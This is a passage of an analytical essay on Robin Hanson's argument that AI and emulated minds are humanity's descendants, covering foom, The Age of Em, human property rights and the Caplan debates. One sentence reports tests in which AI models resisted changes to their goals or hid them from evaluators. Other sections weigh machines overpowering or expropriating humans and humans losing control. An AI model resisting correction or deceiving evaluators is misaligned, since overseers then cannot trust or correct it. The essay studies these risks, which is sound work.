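A lead could also compound if a company's AI did the research that produced its next AI. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. By contrast, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its own progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer in November that AI helping to build its successors had been a major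 factor in the lab's recent gains.

So far this evidence favors Hanson on foom, since several projects are still within months of each other even as AI takes over more of the research. But Anthropic's figure rose very fast in half a year, and a few more rises like that could mean the evidence no longer favors him. None of it is evidence that people will keep up with the machines as a group.

### Whether machines are descendants

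Hanson pressed the comparison with generations hardest in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk at Yudkowsky's institute. They feared that people could not negotiate with machines that were better than us at manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy, and that such machines might incidentally destroy what we value. Hanson quoted this passage with "descendants" in place of their words for machines, and thought it read just as well. He thought the trouble came from faster change, because when lifetimes cover more change, the old have to live with younger people who are more powerful and whose values they dislike.

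Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to slow progress until researchers knew how to build AI with a transparent design and stable, desirable goals. Hanson compared this to political totalitarianism, in which a central power controls social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change. He used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would exert the same control over everything related to values. He wrote that although parents also teach their children values, extreme brainwashing revolts us.

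He also doubted that the plan could work. Transparent AI would have to be among the earliest and most efficient kinds, and either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. That would require a dangerous concentration of power. Still, he granted that the plan belonged among the possible responses.

The person who later reposted the comment online replied that we could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our descendant, and nobody would conclude that we should treat it like a child. Hanson would need to show that machines resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The brainwashing charge also depends on the machine having natural values to override, but its makers have to build it one way or another, and making it unfriendly shapes its values as much as making it friendly does.

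Another reader pointed out that past generations disagreed about things like which god to worship, and that turning the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware would be a much larger departure. Someone else thought Hanson's criticism would be fair if the worry were about emulated human brains, which start with human values, but not if it were about AI systems whose makers have to put the values in.

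Hanson was right about the technology. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that nobody designed to have a transparent set of goals. They also learn from vast amounts of human writing, which makes them more like our descendants than a virus is. But that doesn't mean they will have the values we want them to inherit. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals or hid those goals from evaluators. Humans do this too, so the models' resemblance to us is not especially reassuring.

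### Hanson's more recent view

Hanson has kept this position as AI has advanced. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and could use the resources for something else in the meantime. That argument is weaker now that researchers have powerful systems to test.

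Hanson (2025) responded in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. He summarizes one of their main arguments as the claim that even if you know how evolution or training produced a mind, you know little about what it will want in other circumstances. That claim covers human descendants as well as machines. The title of Hanson's response suggests his objection, which is that if the argument were sound, almost any large change in our descendants would be a reason to expect the worst. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that children inherit human brains and machines do not. The dispute would then return to how much a machine has to share with us to count as a descendant.

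Hanson is now blunter about who would win. In *AI is Acceleration*, he writes that descendants have eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and have adopted new values even when those ancestors disapproved. He adds that ancestors still typically made great sacrifices to help their descendants prosper. Because AIs will "literally be descended from us", he expects them to continue this pattern and win their conflicts with humans. He also thinks human-level AI might offer a way out of what he calls cultural drift, in which human cultures lose the habits that keep a society going.

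In 2012, Hanson had at least suggested that the old generation could protect itself with contracts. Chalmers would hardly be comforted to hear that humans will lose the conflicts because ancestors usually do. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mostly expect to be safe among them, but his original disagreement with Hanson was about whether people would be safe among their machine descendants.

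## The Age of Em: the argument applied to a society of emulated minds

Hanson's 2012 reply to Chalmers made a general argument about generations, without specifying a kind of machine. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) considered a specific kind, working computer copies of human brains. He supposed that people would learn to make these before any other machine that could replace human workers, and he used standard economics, physics and social science to predict the society that would follow. Most of the book is about how the copies would live, but the few pages on humans contain his most detailed account of why much faster and more numerous descendants might leave their ancestors alone.

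### Copies, clans and speed

Hanson calls these copies "ems", short for emulations. Each starts from a scan of one person's brain, and making another copy costs little more than the hardware. An employer with a thousand vacancies can find one excellent worker and copy her a thousand times, so wages fall until they barely cover the computers, energy and cooling an em needs. Humans can't live on such wages, and they lose their jobs.

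Hanson expects most ems to descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em work. All the copies of one original make up a clan, which pools money and bargains on its members' behalf. The law holds a clan liable for what its members do, so it has reason to police them. Humans mostly lack this way of enforcing good behavior.

An em can run faster or slower, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson puts the typical em at about 1,000 times human speed and the economy's doubling time at about a month. He bases the growth rate partly on past growth eras and partly on today's machine shops, which could make machines equivalent to their own in one to three months. The era might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it.

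To a typical em, though, a month is about 83 years. Over 40 years of adult life, an em would see the economy grow by about 40 percent, while a person today can expect sixfold growth over the same span. Neighboring generations of ems would therefore be closer in power than neighboring human generations are now. By Hanson's account of why generations get along, ems should get along well with one another. But only the first em generation would directly follow humans. A year later, humans would be sharing the planet with ems a thousand em years removed from that generation.

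### Retired ems and retired humans

Humans start out owning everything the em economy grows from, including land, shares and patents. Hanson expects their share of wealth to shrink while the total rises fast, so humans as a group become very rich. People without assets would not share in these gains. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that everyone should have assets or insurance for this scenario and should prepare early, because the change could take as little as five years once it began.

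Hanson thinks ems would respect human property mainly for the reason he gave in 2012, that robbing one group would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on. He adds that people today have friends and relatives among the retired, and he calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the em world.

The book adds a second group of retirees, ems that have slowed down. Hanson thinks an em's mind would become inflexible after at most a few centuries of experience, and the em would then have to end or slow down. A slow em costs little to run. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed it costs 10 cents a year, which a 1 percent return on its savings will cover indefinitely. Like humans, such an em is slow,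 lives on investments and would be easy to rob. Hanson thinks both groups may be safe because the strong will protect them through the same institutions that keep peace among the strong.

This argument is better than the 2012 one, because an em who hopes to retire has its own future savings to protect, as well as the general danger of a bad precedent to consider. Hanson concedes that ems, unlike young people today, don't expect to join the group they would be robbing. Ems could protect retired ems without protecting humans. A retired em would also have a clan of working copies to defend it, which hardly any human would have.

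A more serious problem is that the book separates humans from ems, although Hanson had earlier insisted that humans and machines should live mixed together. Humans live far from the em cities, which are hot and packed with hardware. Speed also keeps them apart, since a sentence that takes a human ten seconds to say lasts almost three hours for a typical em. The first ems would remember human husbands, wives and friends, but after three months of human time those ems would be 250 years older and many would have retired. Hanson recommends mixing human and em institutions, which could still work for courts, banks and companies, but friendships between humans and ems would be much harder to maintain.

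Hanson is fairly optimistic about em law. Stored copies of an em could show what it knew and intended at the time of an act. Police could make a short-lived copy of an officer, called a spur, to search private records and report only the crimes it found. He is less sure about war. Poverty might make ems more warlike and age might make them less so, while their large cities might lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. Hanson expects ems to fear the destruction war causes, even if backups give them less reason to fear death. Humans and slow retirees would have particular reason to fear it, because a war would be over before they could react.

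He also expects ems to have less of the inequality between families that has usually led people to redistribute wealth. But this concerns inequality among ems, not between ems and humans. If ems wanted to tax anyone, humans would be an obvious choice, because they would be a tiny, idle and extremely rich minority in a world of workers on subsistence wages. Alexander imagines humans spending enough on a cheeseburger to keep thousands of ems in luxury for life.

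Humans could not count on outvoting ems. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in many cities and firms, and he thinks votes weighted by speed might work better than one vote per em. A human's vote would then count a thousandth as much as a typical em's. Alexander suggests that retired ems might gain outsized political power, as retired Americans have, and use it to protect slow rich people generally. But under speed-weighted voting, retired ems would have even less say than humans if they ran more slowly, and both groups would depend almost entirely on property law.

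### A year of savings and a thousand years of politics

A simple calculation illustrates the risk, using numbers that are not Hanson's. Suppose the economy doubles every month and a human's savings grow at the same rate. If the law keeps the savings safe, they double twelve times in a year, and $10,000 becomes about $41 million. But typical ems experience 1,000 years of politics in that year. If there is a 0.1 percent chance in each em year that they confiscate the savings, the human has only about a 37 percent chance of still having them at the end (0.999^1,000).

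The harm from ems seizing human property depends on whether they take everything at once. If they seize property in one city or industry at a time, a person with widely spread investments might lose 63 percent of them and still finish the year about 1,500 times richer. Hanson advises people to diversify, but that would not protect them against a single decision to confiscate everything humans own.

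The calculation also assumes a constant annual risk. The risk might fall as institutions became established, and Hanson thinks the em world would feel more stable than ours. Still, keeping it as low as 0.1 percent a year would be hard. Few human states have gone close to a thousand years without seizing the property of some unpopular group.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, had already made a similar calculation. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, and found a chance of around 40 percent per human year. That figure requires about a hundred em generations in a human year. If ems lived through only 1,000 years in that time, and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be 40 generations and the chance would be about 18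 percent. But Hanson sometimes speaks of several millennia, which would bring the chance close to Caplan's figure.

Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and had never told anyone not to worry. He added that he could say little about what would follow the em era, even if humans survived it. This is a large concession to Chalmers, because ems are very able people running fast, some way short of AI++. Chalmers's worry about superintelligence therefore still applies to whatever era follows the one the book describes.

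Unsatisfied, Caplan wrote in a rejoinder, also called *The Age of Em* (Bet On It), that his argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out within a year, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it. "Likely" is a little strong for 40 percent, but the same risk in each of two years would add up to a 64 percent chance.

Hanson and Caplan debated in October 2016. Caplan then reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to thinking there was a 30 percent chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in a comment, "I intended to say at most, not at least", and added that he wasn't sure what he had actually said. So he meant 30 percent as an upper limit, and his best guess may have been much lower. But even a 30 percent risk over that year would require only about one chance in 2,800 per em year, so ems could keep the peace far better than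 humans ever have and still be very dangerous to humans within a year.

Caplan also rejected the growth forecast. He thought zoning, regulation and shortages of natural resources would hold growth back, and put the odds that ems would make the economy start doubling monthly at one in a million. Hanson answered that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry without stopping them. If Caplan is right about growth but ems still run at 1,000 times human speed, humans are worse off than under Hanson's forecast. If the economy doubled once a year, humans would still face a thousand em years of political risk in that time, but their money would only double.

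Hanson seems to mind human extinction less than his critics do. *Robin's answers to my three questions* (Econlib, 2016) is Caplan's report of how Hanson rated possible futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never developed AI and eventually died out naturally. He gave a 5 to one that reached the em era, and a 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. Caplan was appalled. Hanson protested that 0.1 was a huge harm if the total value of the future was huge, and that it was bizarre to deny ems moral value because of what they were made of. Chalmers wanted to know how humans could survive, but on Hanson's ratings their survival is a small part of what is at stake.

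### Whether copied minds keep human values

Ems avoid Chalmers's problem of how to give machines human values, because each em begins with the memories, habits and loyalties of a particular person. Chalmers preferred to start with emulated brains for this reason. Hanson's description of machines as our descendants is also much easier to accept for ems, because they remember having human parents.

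But human values have never stopped people from robbing and killing one another. Competition in the em economy would also make some values more common without anyone having to alter individual minds, because clans that worked harder would get more copies. Hanson expects ems to be more religious and hierarchical than people in rich countries today, and to care less about leisure.

Alexander thinks they would tamper as well. Hanson allows for small "tweaks" to em minds, and Alexander imagines employers using the equivalent of strong stimulants to keep workers focused, or controlling the parts of their brains that produce pleasure. He fears this would lead to an economy without people in it. A company that makes car batteries might replace its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with software. Automated banks might then replace its shareholders, other automated companies might replace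 its customers, and the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone. He sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one of fully tweaked ems.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form relationships that also matter at work. He also pointed out that Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding job, was just the sort of person the em economy would copy. This is a good argument against crude drugging in the early em era, but it is weaker over a thousand em years of experiments, and Hanson said he offered no long-term assurances.

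This matters for humans too, because an em that wants only its next task won't be saving for retirement and so has no reason of its own to defend savers. Alexander still accepted that ordinary humans could probably survive on their investments for at least a while, even in the economy he feared.

Caplan expected the opposite imbalance of power, arguing that most ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. People wouldn't regard them as human, and their makers could choose docile brains to copy. Employers usually can't tell how much a worker is capable of, which makes threats hard to use well. With ems, they could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish any later copy that did less.

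Caplan was replying to *The Future of Slavery*, where Hanson had argued that owners used close control and pain mainly for simple work, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs often had some discretion and kept part of their earnings. Hanson also wrote that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, "about 10% in the Roman Empire and US south". The figure for the South is far too low, since the 1860 census counted roughly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. His better point is that the first ems would come from successful volunteers whose brains did not survive the scan, and these people would be unlikely to agree to be scanned if they expected to wake up as slaves.

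Caplan's best example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did difficult, creative work in fear of their lives. But somebody has to watch such workers. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked on an em once a day would leave it unsupervised for what felt to the em like three or four years, about as long as sailors were away on the longest voyages. He also asked what would stop ems from starting their own companies and getting rich before humans could react. Owners could hire other ems as overseers, but then the overseers would be in charge. I don't see how humans could keep much control over a society that ran a thousand times faster than they did.

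If they somehow could, humans would be in little danger and would not need Hanson's institutions. Caplan, who doesn't believe that ems would be conscious, calls this a great outcome. If he is wrong about consciousness, the outcome would be slavery on a larger scale than any in history.

### The forecast that ems would come first

All this assumes that ems arrive before other machines that can do most human work. Hanson guessed that ems would arrive within about a century, when other AI would be less than halfway to human ability. He expected the em economy to double many times before other AI caught up. Even then, he thought AI was very unlikely to grow explosively in one small place and take over the world.

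Hanson made fun of that last possibility. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he cites Chalmers's 2010 paper, among others, for the idea of a rapid local intelligence explosion, and writes that it "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". The citation is a little unfair, because Chalmers's argument did not depend on the explosion being rapid or local. Alexander complained that, without the villain, the idea was just that some group might build an AI able to improve itself, and that this was no stranger than civilization passing from humans to ems in a year or two.

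Hanson's evidence about AI came from informal conversations with researchers who had been in the field for at least 20 years. He asked how far the field had advanced toward human ability in that time, and according to Alexander they typically said 5 to 10 percent. At that rate, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in under 50 years, and had relied on a few enthusiastic futurists to estimate when ems would arrive. He added that engineers had built cars without imitating muscles, and that researchers working on brain emulation were still struggling to reproduce the behavior of a worm with very few neurons.

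Ten years later, Alexander looks right that AI would come before emulated minds. The AI that now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code and leads part of Anthropic's research did not come from scanned brains. People still supervise this work, so Hanson's forecast has not strictly failed, but it could now come true only if AI stalled for a very long time or neuroscience made an extraordinary advance.

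Brain emulation is much further behind. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs. AI might greatly speed up the work, but then ems would arrive in a world that already had very capable machines.

Hanson has nevertheless become more confident in the book. He originally expected it to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and in far fewer once he allowed that they might not. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised his estimate to 80 percent, without making it depend on those assumptions. But he was now asking what would happen once ems were as cheap as the median human worker, and he thought the scenario would still be fairly relevant if they earned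 only 10 percent of world income. That could be true even if other AI came first.

It wouldn't help much with the conflict between humans and machines, because the other machines would already have power. Like ems, they could be fast and easy to copy, and the many copies of one AI model are a little like a clan. But they would not remember human families, and they might not save for a slow retirement. Hanson thought his approach could apply beyond ems. In a proposal published by Open Philanthropy, he offered to spend three years on a similar analysis of a "multipolar scenario" for other AI, in which no single system dominates.
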